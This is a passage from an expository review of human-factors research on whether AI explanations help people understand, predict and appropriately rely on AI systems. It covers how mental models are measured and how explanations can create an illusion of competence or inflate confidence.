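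The researchers call such explanations leaky because readers need to know details that the display hides to interpret it correctly. In a larger online test, some participants saw either these curves or a chart of each feature's contribution, with only a brief note on what it showed. The explanation did not answer six of the ten questions, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants chose it 28.7% of the time with the chart and 16.4% of the time with the curves. They did much better on the questions that the explanation did answer, so most of them could read the display, but they also inferred things it did not show.

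### How a system works and when it fails

Bayes' rule also applies to judging whether a particular output is right. Suppose the chest-pain system cites age, blood pressure and the heart tracing every time it recommends discharge, whether or not the recommendation is right. The list is then no evidence about whether a given recommendation is right.

Chen, Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this point in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022). They assume that a method computes the explanation from the model alone and that the model's output is already its best guess. Under these assumptions, a reader who has seen the output but has no knowledge of the task cannot learn anything more from the explanation about whether the output is correct. The explanation can still help that reader predict what the model will do.

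Their example is an alien who knows no human language and uses an AI that sorts articles by topic. If the AI highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the AI connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but can't judge whether the connection makes sense. A human reader can ask whether a highlighted word is relevant to the topic and whether the AI is right to count it for or against that topic, as the doctors did with asthma.

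Knowledge of the task can also mislead. Chen and colleagues mention an AI that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as important. The word was a useful clue in that dataset because the fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. But a sensible reader might think the AI had made a mistake, since a city's name seems to have nothing to do with honesty, and wrongly reject its advice.

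Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested whether ordinary people can use a model's curves to find its errors. They trained an additive model to predict hourly bicycle rentals but gave it too little data, so some curves were implausible. In one, demand rose in high winds. The 42 participants studied the curves and practised on 16 cases with feedback. They then had to pick out the ranges where the model was badly wrong. They chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. On questions about how the model behaves, they scored 48%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Allowing for lucky guesses, participants knew about a third of the answers about the model's behaviour and a fifth of those about its errors.

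Participants' own predictions were nevertheless more accurate than the model's, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with 121. They may have relied on the curves, the feedback or their knowledge that few people cycle in strong winds. Every participant saw the curves, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped.

### Interactive explanation

Weld and Bansal recognise that a complete account of what a large neural network computes would be too long for anyone to understand, while any shorter account leaves out something that may matter. They propose making explanations interactive, so that users can keep asking questions until they are satisfied. A user could ask why the AI did not give a different answer, request more detail about one group of cases, or see the training examples that most influenced the output. The user could also edit the input to see what changes, or correct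 the model.

In one imagined conversation, a user questions an AI that tells dogs from fish. The AI correctly labels a picture of a fish, and the user asks for an explanation, which highlights regions that make the user suspect the AI is relying on the background. The user asks for the most influential training pictures, then removes the background from the original picture and submits it again. This last step is a strong test in the sense of Bayes' rule, because an AI that relied on the background would probably change its answer, while one that recognised the fish would not. The evidence also comes from the AI's behaviour, so it does not depend on the explanation being faithful. However, the user had to suspect the background before testing it, and a less suspicious user might have been satisfied with the first answer.

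Weld and Bansal did not test the idea, but others have since tested parts of it. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports large randomised experiments on three tasks. People found an AI more useful when they could explore its explanations, but they performed little better, and exploring them may have reinforced their biases.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 306 people who decided on loan applications with an AI's advice. Some explored five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and others got the same explanations through a chatbot. Both groups could change an applicant's details and see the new prediction. The researchers write in their summary that conversation improved understanding, but their planned statistical test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the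 scripted chatbots. People whose chatbot used a large language model did worse than the other groups on the one objective measure of understanding. That measure compared the features people said had guided their own decisions with the features that mattered most to the AI. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly, so the measure is a poor guide to people's mental models.

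Kruschel and colleagues also compared two kinds of help with the bicycle model's curves. Half of their participants could ask a chatbot questions, and the rest had a fixed set of questions and answers. The chatbot group identified 34% of the errors and the other group 31%, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small sample.

Xuan and colleagues found the clearest improvement when they tested two kinds of chatbot. The first answered each question with whichever explanation suited it, but the nine people they interviewed often kept their misreadings because the chatbot never told them they had misread the first explanation. The second chatbot pointed out what the current explanation could not show, then offered one that could. In the online test with 316 people, those who had used this version recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions with the chart and 60.6% with the curves,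 although they no longer had the chatbot during the test. Those who had used a version that only pointed out the limits recognised 49.7% and 34.3%. Participants also got better at the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to reply "cannot tell" more often.

These participants learned what an explanation covers, which people need to know to draw correct inferences from it. The test did not measure whether they could predict the AI's errors. None of these experiments shows that exploring an AI in the way Weld and Bansal imagined teaches people its error boundary better than seeing a fixed explanation does.

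Newer systems make such exploration harder. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan, Weld and colleagues, 2024) warns that people who try to discover an AI's abilities through informal experiments may form incomplete or inaccurate mental models. An AI agent may also handle the same request differently each time. When asked for a chart, for example, it may fetch the data from an online service one time and generate it from memory the next. A user who finds the first chart accurate has learned little about the accuracy of the second.

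## How a person's mental model of an AI is measured

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people write, predict or choose. The review *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* found that some studies test what people know about one system, while others look for people's theories about a whole class of systems. It also found that the choice of method depends more on the kind of system and the customs of the research community than on any theory of mental models, and it offers nine guidelines for choosing more deliberately. Sanchez and colleagues point out that results are hard to compare because each method makes its own assumptions about what counts as a mental model.

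To test whether explanations make people's beliefs about an AI more accurate, a researcher has to know both what people believe the AI can do and what it can actually do.

### Ratings and descriptions

The simplest measure is a rating. Participants might rate an AI's ability to recognise colours from 1 to 5, and the researcher would compare the average ratings of people who saw explanations and people who did not. A higher rating reflects a more accurate mental model only if the AI is good at recognising colours. Researchers can make sure they know whether it is by giving the system a known defect, as Sieker and colleagues did when they gave theirs greyscale pictures. Ratings also have no fixed unit, so two people who expect the same number of errors may give the AI a 3 and a 4.

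Participants can also describe in their own words how the AI works. Sanchez and colleagues list ways to collect these descriptions, including interviews, drawings and "teach-back", in which participants explain the system to someone else. Researchers often score the answers with a rubric, a list of correct ideas that earn points. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used a rubric to score comments from 69 people about an AI that played an expanded version of tic-tac-toe.

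Asking people to describe an AI can reveal beliefs that researchers didn't think to ask about, such as a programmer's mistaken idea of which files an agent can read. But this method also favors articulate people. A participant may repeat phrases from an explanation without being able to apply them, while an experienced doctor may sense which recommendations to check but be unable to say why.

### Estimates of accuracy

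Researchers can check a numerical estimate more easily than a description. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports an experiment in which 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of another player, which was an AI for some participants and a person for others. The researchers chose AI systems whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human players. Two-thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each estimate.

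An estimate of 9 out of 12 can reflect a belief that the AI is able or a belief that the questions are easy. To separate the two, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of test questions together. Its basic equation is

x = f(a − d),

where x is a player's score on a set, a is the player's ability and d is the difficulty of the set. The function f turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12, with some randomness. The researchers applied the same equation to the participants' guesses:

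x° = f(a° − d°).

Here x° is the score a participant expects the AI to get, a° is the ability the participant attributes to it, and d° is how hard the set seems for an AI. Many participants judged the same sets, so the researchers could estimate ability and difficulty separately.

They then compared two versions of the model on estimates they had held back. One version assumes that people attribute a single general ability to the AI, and the other assumes a separate ability for each of the four topics. The four-ability version typically gave a probability of about 18% to the estimate a participant had actually made, compared with 16% for the one-ability version and 8% for a random guess among the 13 possible scores. People therefore did distinguish between topics, though the four-ability version was only modestly better.

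Participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average, compared with 0.8 for another person. Those who got feedback made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated accurate AI players about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. Some participants had a weak AI and at first underestimated its scores in mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including those two.

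Participants also used themselves as a guide more when predicting another person's performance than when predicting an AI's. Without feedback, those who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to do badly too, but hardly changed their expectations of an AI.

Asking people to estimate the AI's total score does not test whether they know which questions it will miss. The participants also saw no explanations, so the study measured what they believed beforehand and what they learned from scores.

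### Forward simulation

In a forward simulation test, participants predict the AI's output on a given input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a careful version of this test to evaluate five kinds of explanation with 32 trained undergraduates. One AI classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. (This is Mohit Bansal, not the Gagan Bansal of the Marvin experiments.)

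Participants first studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the AI's outputs, then predicted the AI's outputs on 16 or 32 new cases. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the AI's outputs on the new cases again. The score is the share of outputs they predicted correctly. Because participants could not look back at the examples while predicting, the test also depends on memory, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

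Counting predictions as right or wrong works well when the AI has two possible outputs. A game-playing AI may have dozens of possible moves, and a participant who picks its second choice understands it better than one who picks a terrible move. Hamid and colleagues therefore used a measure called loss in value, which another team had proposed:

loss = the AI's value for its own move − the AI's value for the predicted move.

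A participant's prediction of the AI's move can be scored by loss in value, which is the value the AI gives its chosen move minus the value it gives the predicted move. If the chosen move is worth 60, predicting a move worth 58 loses 2 points and predicting one worth 5 loses 55. Hamid and colleagues compared two versions of an explanation over 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the versions on one prediction, while loss in value showed differences on six.

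Only one of the two versions listed the AI's five best options for its previous move. The list helped on three of the six predictions because the game was continuing along the same lines. The game had just changed course before the other three, and people who relied on the old list did worse on those.

### Counterfactual simulation

In a counterfactual simulation test, participants see an input and the AI's output, then predict its output on an altered input. In one example from Hase and Bansal, the AI had classed the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict how the AI would class "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which it also classed as positive. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that no real reviewer would write such a sentence, but they wanted to test the AI's behaviour on unusual inputs as well.

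The score depends heavily on how the questions are altered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict a language model's answers to yes/no questions. Without explanations, participants were right 82% of the time when the altered question changed a quantity word, such as "all birds" to "some birds", but only 36% of the time when it reversed a background assumption.

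Altering a question can also produce a follow-up that tests knowledge the explanation doesn't cover. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing real records that differ in at most two features, such as two patients who differ only in age and cholesterol.

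Researchers use both forward and counterfactual tests to calculate simulation gain:

simulation gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations.

Mayne and colleagues, who used language models in place of human predictors, also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise people's accuracy in predicting an AI from 60% to 70% on one task and from 90% to 95% on another, the gains are 10 and 5 percentage points. The normalised gains, which measure the share of errors removed, are 25% and 50%. A normalised gain of zero means explanations made no difference, and a negative one means they misled people. The measure is unreliable when people already predict almost perfectly, because a few lucky guesses can then change it a lot.

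### Telling successes from failures

To test whether participants know the error boundary, a researcher can ask them to predict whether the AI will be right instead of what it will output. The researcher has to score the answers carefully, because most AI systems that people use are right most of the time.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. Ana predicts "right" for every case. Ben judges each case separately and identifies 64 of the 80 successes and 16 of the 20 failures.

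| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Successes identified | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Failures identified | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |

Ana and Ben both have an accuracy of 80%, although Ana cannot tell the AI's successes from its failures. Balanced accuracy shows the difference because it averages the share of successes and the share of failures that each person identifies. Ana gets (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%, the same as she would expect from tossing a coin. Ben gets (80% + 80%) / 2, or 80%.

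### Choices to accept or override

The measure closest to real use is what people do with the AI's advice. Participants see a recommendation and accept or override it, and the researcher calculates two rates:

acceptance of correct advice = correct recommendations accepted / all correct recommendations

rejection of wrong advice = wrong recommendations overridden / all wrong recommendations.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, both at high rates. If Ana and Ben act on their predictions, Ana accepts all the correct advice but rejects none of the wrong advice, while Ben accepts 80% of the correct advice and rejects 80% of the wrong advice.

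The value of Ben's knowledge depends on what happens when he overrides the AI. In the game with Marvin, overriding always produced the right answer, but the player gave up the 4 cents they could have earned. Under those payoffs, Ana would make nothing from the 100 cases and Ben would make $1.92. But if the cases were yes/no questions and overriding meant choosing the opposite answer, Ben would correct 16 of the AI's mistakes and change 16 of its right answers to wrong ones, leaving him with 80 correct decisions, the same as Ana. Simple regret, the measure used in the Marvin experiments, takes such losses into account.

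People's choices are an uncertain guide to their mental models of an AI because people also use their own knowledge, as they did with the distorted pictures of everyday objects. Someone who agrees with a recommendation may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers can check by asking for the person's own answer first, but this may change the behaviour they want to measure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which people made their best decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's.

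### Other reasons for a higher score

A participant who is supposed to predict the AI's answer may give their own instead. If a doctor diagnoses every patient correctly and an AI is right about 90% of them, the doctor can predict 90% of the AI's diagnoses just by making their own. Explanations that help people solve the problem would then seem to improve their mental model of the AI. Hong and Roth told their participants to predict the answer of a "robot" rather than give their own, but participants may not always follow such instructions. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the AI got right and wrong, so that anyone who always gave the true answer would score 50%. However, their participants see an AI that is wrong far more often than usual, so they cannot learn its normal error rate.

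An explanation can also reveal the answer that participants are supposed to predict. LIME's display, for example, can include the AI's predicted output, so a participant who sees it for the test case only has to read the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for explanation and prediction. In their own forward test, they explained one set of cases and tested people on another.

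Explanations may teach people about the task instead of the AI. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had a language model predict how other models would answer questions about a passage of text. Giving the predictor the step-by-step reasoning of one model, Llama 3, raised the share of Llama 3's answers it predicted exactly by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of two other models by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which helps in predicting any competent reader. A study with human participants could check for this by showing some of them another system's explanations.

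Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for an effect of explanations. In the trivia experiment, people's estimates improved quickly with feedback alone. Hase and Bansal gave no feedback between their two rounds of predictions, but before the second round of the forward test, all participants studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations. The researchers attribute any improvement to the explanations, but some of it may have come from the extra study. They can't rule this out because no control group repeated the test without explanations.

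### Satisfaction, understanding and performance

Researchers can also mistake satisfaction for understanding. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Its questionnaire includes statements such as "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail", which users rate after working with the system. In a small trial, eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Well-written explanations by experts averaged 42.75 points, and deliberately poor ones averaged 30.00. This slight evidence suggests that the questionnaire can detect large differences in quality. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, and they recommend measuring satisfaction and mental models separately.

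People's ratings of explanations and their own confidence may be poor measures of how well they understand an AI. Hase and Bansal's participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the AI's reasons, but the ratings did not predict who would do well on the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a small benefit or none. In Hong and Roth's study with 28 people, explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

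Buçinca and colleagues tested whether ratings and prediction tests can stand in for real decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, each with a simulated AI's prediction of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the meals. One showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the meals. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error participants could discover by comparing the photographs.

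In one experiment, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content, saw an explanation and predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 102 people made their own decision about each meal, and most of them were shown the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Trusted this AI more, after predicting | 58% | 42% |
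| Trusted this AI more, after deciding | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Performance on the prediction test did not differ between the explanation that showed similar plates and the one that listed ingredients. People who made real decisions caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates, but they trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. A researcher who relied on those trust ratings would have chosen the explanation that left more errors uncorrected.

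The last two rows of the table correspond to the two rates of appropriate reliance, since a correct answer to a yes/no question means accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice. The difference between similar plates and ingredients almost disappears in overall accuracy. With the AI right three-quarters of the time, the rates give about 74% correct decisions with similar plates and 73% with ingredients.

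Explanations helped on average. People decided correctly 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. The prediction test has a similar weakness. Participants knew each meal's true fat content, so they could have predicted about 75% of the AI's decisions by assuming it was always right, but they predicted only 64%.

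Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because a prediction test forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making decisions can skip them and follow the advice. They did not measure attention directly, but a further study with 11 people fits this account. Participants made the same decisions about meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction test had. Having to talk about the explanations may have made participants think harder about them, so studying mental models this way can also change how people use the AI.

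## How people judge an AI's competence from its explanations

Users know how people explain things, but they seldom know how easily an AI that lacks an ability could give the same explanation as one that has it. Research on how people read explanations suggests that users judge an AI largely by the standard they would apply to a person.

### Comparing the AI with oneself

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people expect an AI to answer as they would themselves. Under this theory, an explanation changes that expectation if it differs from the one they would have given.

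The researchers tested the theory with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the AI. Participants saw a photograph and two labels, one of which was correct, and had to say which one the AI had chosen. In one trial the labels were "toaster" and "quill". People who saw only the photograph leaned towards "toaster", but those who also saw the map were strongly convinced, correctly, that the AI had chosen "quill".

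According to the theory, people compare the highlighted area with the areas they would have marked to justify each label. With two labels, the researchers' equation comes down to

odds of "quill" after seeing the map = odds before × exp(λ(s₁ − s₂)).

Here s₁ is the similarity between the map and the area a person would mark for "quill", and s₂ is the same for "toaster". Both run from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly people respond to the difference. Suppose that before seeing the map, someone thinks there is a 27% chance that the AI chose "quill", and that s₁ is 0.8, s₂ is 0.3 and λ is 5. Seeing the map raises the odds from 0.37 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. If s₁ and s₂ were equal, the map would not change the odds.

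In the experiment, 41 people made predictions without maps and 46 made them with maps, for the same 89 photographs. Other participants outlined the areas they thought important for each label, and the researchers got the values of s from these outlines. The AI had classified only 30 of the photographs (34%) correctly, because the researchers deliberately included many that it got wrong. People without maps expected it to choose the correct label 73% of the time.

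Maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right. A map that highlights a strange area is often a sign of a mistake, but the AI sometimes relies on a strange area and still gets the right answer. The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the AI fails. In this experiment it was 8 points. If the effects were the same for an AI that is right 90% of the time, maps would make predictions slightly worse:

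0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3 points.

The estimated loss of 3 points is uncertain and could be zero, but even then the average benefit would be only 1.4 points.

Maps made people's predictions less accurate for 33 of the 89 photographs. The accuracy the theory predicted for each photograph correlated at 0.86 with the accuracy the researchers observed. Some of that agreement arises because the researchers used the answers of people without maps as the starting odds, but the full theory predicted accuracy better than those answers alone.

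These results support part of the claim that explanations improve mental models. People learned from the maps that the AI was not detecting what they saw, but they learned this because the difference was visible. If an AI's explanation looks like one a person would give, readers have no reason to stop assuming that the AI works as they do.

### Attributing beliefs and desires

People also describe an AI's behaviour in the terms they use for each other. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that readers treat an AI as an actor with its own picture of the world. Their example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h, so it drove at 50, and a bump it could not detect threw it off the road. A reader will understand that the car "believed" the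 limit was 50 and "wanted" to drive at that speed. The sign and the debris explain that belief, while the bump helped cause the crash without affecting it.

This way of thinking can produce good predictions. Someone who understands the crash this way will expect the car to misread other signs until somebody cleans the camera. But Jacovi and colleagues warn that people fill gaps in an explanation with their own experience. A human driver who misread the sign would probably slow down on seeing children near the road, so the reader may assume the car would too. Similarly, a reader may take a remark about green trees as a sign of colour vision, because a person who makes it has normally seen the colour. The researchers examined a wide range of explanation methods and concluded that every one leaves out something readers need, such as the causes of the AI's "belief" or the alternative outcome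 to compare with the real one.

Jacovi and colleagues think readers can correct such mistakes. They see explanation as a process in which the reader forms a mental model, finds behaviour that contradicts it and revises it. Users who see only one explanation per case, and who rarely learn whether the AI was right, have few chances to find contradictions. The argument is theoretical and rests on earlier experiments, including a classic one in which people attributed human behaviour to simple moving shapes.

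### Believing what someone has explained

Weld and Bansal say explanations can mislead in another way. They cite the psychologist Koehler as finding that simply presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think it more likely to be true. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), supports a narrower conclusion. In the experiments it covers, people became more confident in a claim after explaining it themselves, or in a scenario after imagining it. Koehler argues that people who try to explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and look for ways the evidence fits it, neglecting the alternatives. For example, a doctor who has to explain why a patient might have a blood clot will think of the patient's long flight and may forget about the strained muscle. A doctor who only reads an AI's reasons may not go through this process.

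Later experiments found a similar effect in people who receive explanations. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) studied claims like "cows give more milk when they listen to classical music", which someone might explain by saying that music relaxes cows. Across five experiments, explanations affected both people's confidence in the claim and how reliable they thought the explainer was. The effect on confidence was greater when the explainer's reliability was low. If this also holds for AI systems, explanations will raise people's confidence most when they come from the least reliable systems.

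Weld and Bansal also cite a finding that the effect grows when someone explains a new fact in the same way as earlier ones. Most AI systems present every explanation in the same format, so the effect may be particularly strong for their users.

### First impressions

A person's view of an AI may also depend on which of its abilities they see first. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. They had 110 students use a tool that searches cooking videos for actions, objects and places to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. All the students checked the same rules, but some started with rules that exposed the tool's weaknesses and others with rules that showed its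 strengths.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first later underestimated how good it was at the things it recognised well. Those who saw its strengths first judged them more accurately, but made more mistakes when checking the rules, probably because they relied on the tool too much. The order made no significant difference to how accurately students judged the tool's weaknesses.

About half of the students saw explanations showing which parts of a video the tool had relied on and its confidence in each thing it had detected. Nourani and colleagues had expected the explanations to weaken the influence of first impressions and improve the students' mental models, but found neither effect. When students predicted whether the tool would match certain video frames to a search, they were right 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations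 made them more confident in these predictions, however.

First impressions may matter less in other settings. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box where an AI had supposedly found a face, and either confirmed the box or moved it. Halfway through the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for some participants and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order had a small effect on how closely participants followed the AI and none on how accurate and trustworthy they considered it.

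The tasks may partly explain the difference. Nourani and colleagues' students chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the tool. Pesenti and colleagues' participants checked every output themselves, so they relied less on a general impression of the AI when deciding whether to accept an output. Pesenti and colleagues also asked about the AI's overall accuracy and trustworthiness, not about particular strengths, where Nourani and colleagues had found the effect.

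### Systems that could not see colour

Sieker and colleagues tested directly whether explanations help people discover what an AI cannot do. They gave three systems that answer questions about pictures some pictures in colour and others in greyscale, as if a camera had broken. Participants always saw the colour version and did not know about the greyscale versions. The researchers kept only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so the missing colour was the likely cause of every wrong answer.

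Half of the pictures were photographs and half were computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For one scene, the question was whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. The system correctly answered "no" when the picture was in colour. When it was in greyscale, the system answered "yes" and explained that there was a large yellow shiny cylinder and there were two metal spheres and a metal cube. The scene contained no large yellow shiny object, and the right answer would have been "no" even if the description had been accurate.

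Of the 160 participants, 80 saw only the answers and 80 also saw the explanations. Each judged 32 of 128 items. They said whether the answer was correct and rated the AI from 1 to 5 on recognising colours, shapes and materials, understanding the general scene, and overall competence.

The researchers expected people without explanations to rate all the abilities similarly low after a wrong answer, because they could not tell which one had failed. They expected people with explanations to notice the problem with colour and rate colour recognition lower than the other abilities, and no higher than people without explanations rated it. They also expected the switch to greyscale to lower ratings of the other abilities less among people with explanations than among people without them.

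The table shows the average ratings for wrong answers, based on the two systems that the researchers tested with each kind of picture.

| Rated ability | Generated scenes, answer only | Generated scenes, with explanation | Photographs, answer only | Photographs, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Shapes | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Materials | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
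| General scene | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Overall competence | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour recognition. The individual systems' average ratings for colour recognition were between 1.69 and 1.84 without explanations and between 1.93 and 2.36 with them. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence.

Participants thought better of the AI's abilities when it explained its answers, even though they usually recognised that the answers were wrong. They correctly judged the greyscale answers to be wrong about 88% of the time without explanations and 90% of the time with them. They also saw that the explanations did not fit the images, rating their consistency between 1.5 and 2.0 on average, but found them fairly fluent, with average ratings of about 3.3 to 3.5.

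Some of the higher ratings may have been justified. The systems received the shapes in the pictures but not the colours, so an explanation that correctly mentioned a metal sphere was evidence that the system could recognise one, whereas a bare "yes" was not. The higher rating for colour recognition was clearly an error, because no system could detect colour in these pictures.

Sieker and colleagues put this error down to the systems' ability to guess colours from the question or the context. Such guessing should work better for photographs than for generated scenes, and the ratings fit this. For generated scenes, people rated the systems' colour recognition 0.33 points below the average of the other three abilities without explanations and 0.65 points below it with them, so explanations did help people see that colour was the particular problem. For photographs, the gap shrank from 0.19 points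 without explanations to 0.09 with them. The researchers did not test this contrast, and it rests on only two systems for each kind of picture. People may also have paid more attention to colour in the generated scenes because nearly all the questions about them mentioned a colour, compared with 3 of the 64 about photographs.

When the systems received colour and answered correctly, explanations hardly changed the ratings of the separate abilities overall, and the average rating of competence fell from 4.48 to 4.29. The fall was due to one system, PJ-X, whose competence rating dropped from 4.50 to 3.71. Participants thought its explanations fitted the pictures less well than those of the other systems. The data show that explanations improved people's view of a system only when its answers were wrong, although Sieker and colleagues write that they do so whatever its performance. Because explanations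 raised the low ratings and not the high ones, they made it harder to tell systems that received colour from systems that did not. The difference in rated colour recognition between the two groups was 2.7 points without explanations and 2.2 with them.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about mental models. Each participant saw a mixture of systems, some that could see colour and some that could not, but the instructions described a single AI system. Participants could not learn one system's weaknesses over time, as Marvin's players did, and anyone who believed there was only one system had good evidence that it could sometimes see colour. The ratings are therefore closer to first reactions than to settled mental models. Participants without explanations also rated colour recognition lower than shapes, materials or understanding of the scene, which the researchers had not expected.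 They had apparently worked out part of the problem from the questions and wrong answers alone, so there was less for them to learn from explanations.

The systems are also old. Two of them used a compressed version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the researchers deliberately left out general-purpose chatbots. A current model might give more accurate reasons or more convincing guesses about missing details.

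### Longer explanations from language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with language models when they asked 301 people to judge, from a model's explanation, how likely its answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Most participants could not have answered the multiple-choice questions reliably, so they had to depend on what the model wrote.

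The researchers measured how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. People who read the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that people did not get from the explanations.

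People also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This finding depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who judged the models by their usual performance on easier questions would have overestimated their accuracy. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

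In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", for a median of 9 words. People were most confident in the answers after long explanations and least confident after the version without reasons, but the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons, which was evidence of no effect under the researchers' statistical test.

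People were less confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was not sure, and Steyvers and colleagues calculated that people would judge answers better if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But in the experiment, the researchers had told the models how sure to sound. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader could easily have mistaken this for a real reason to doubt the answer.

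Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes of overconfident explanations. Developers train language models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. Once a model has produced an answer, it may also generate whatever text best fits that answer. The experiments did not test either idea.

All three models are now well behind the best available, but Hong and Roth's 2026 experiment also found that explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. However, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* found that brief rationales did not make an AI seem more capable. Length may be one reason for the difference. People may also react differently when they rate an assistant's general intelligence than when they judge a particular answer.

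### Expert and lay readers

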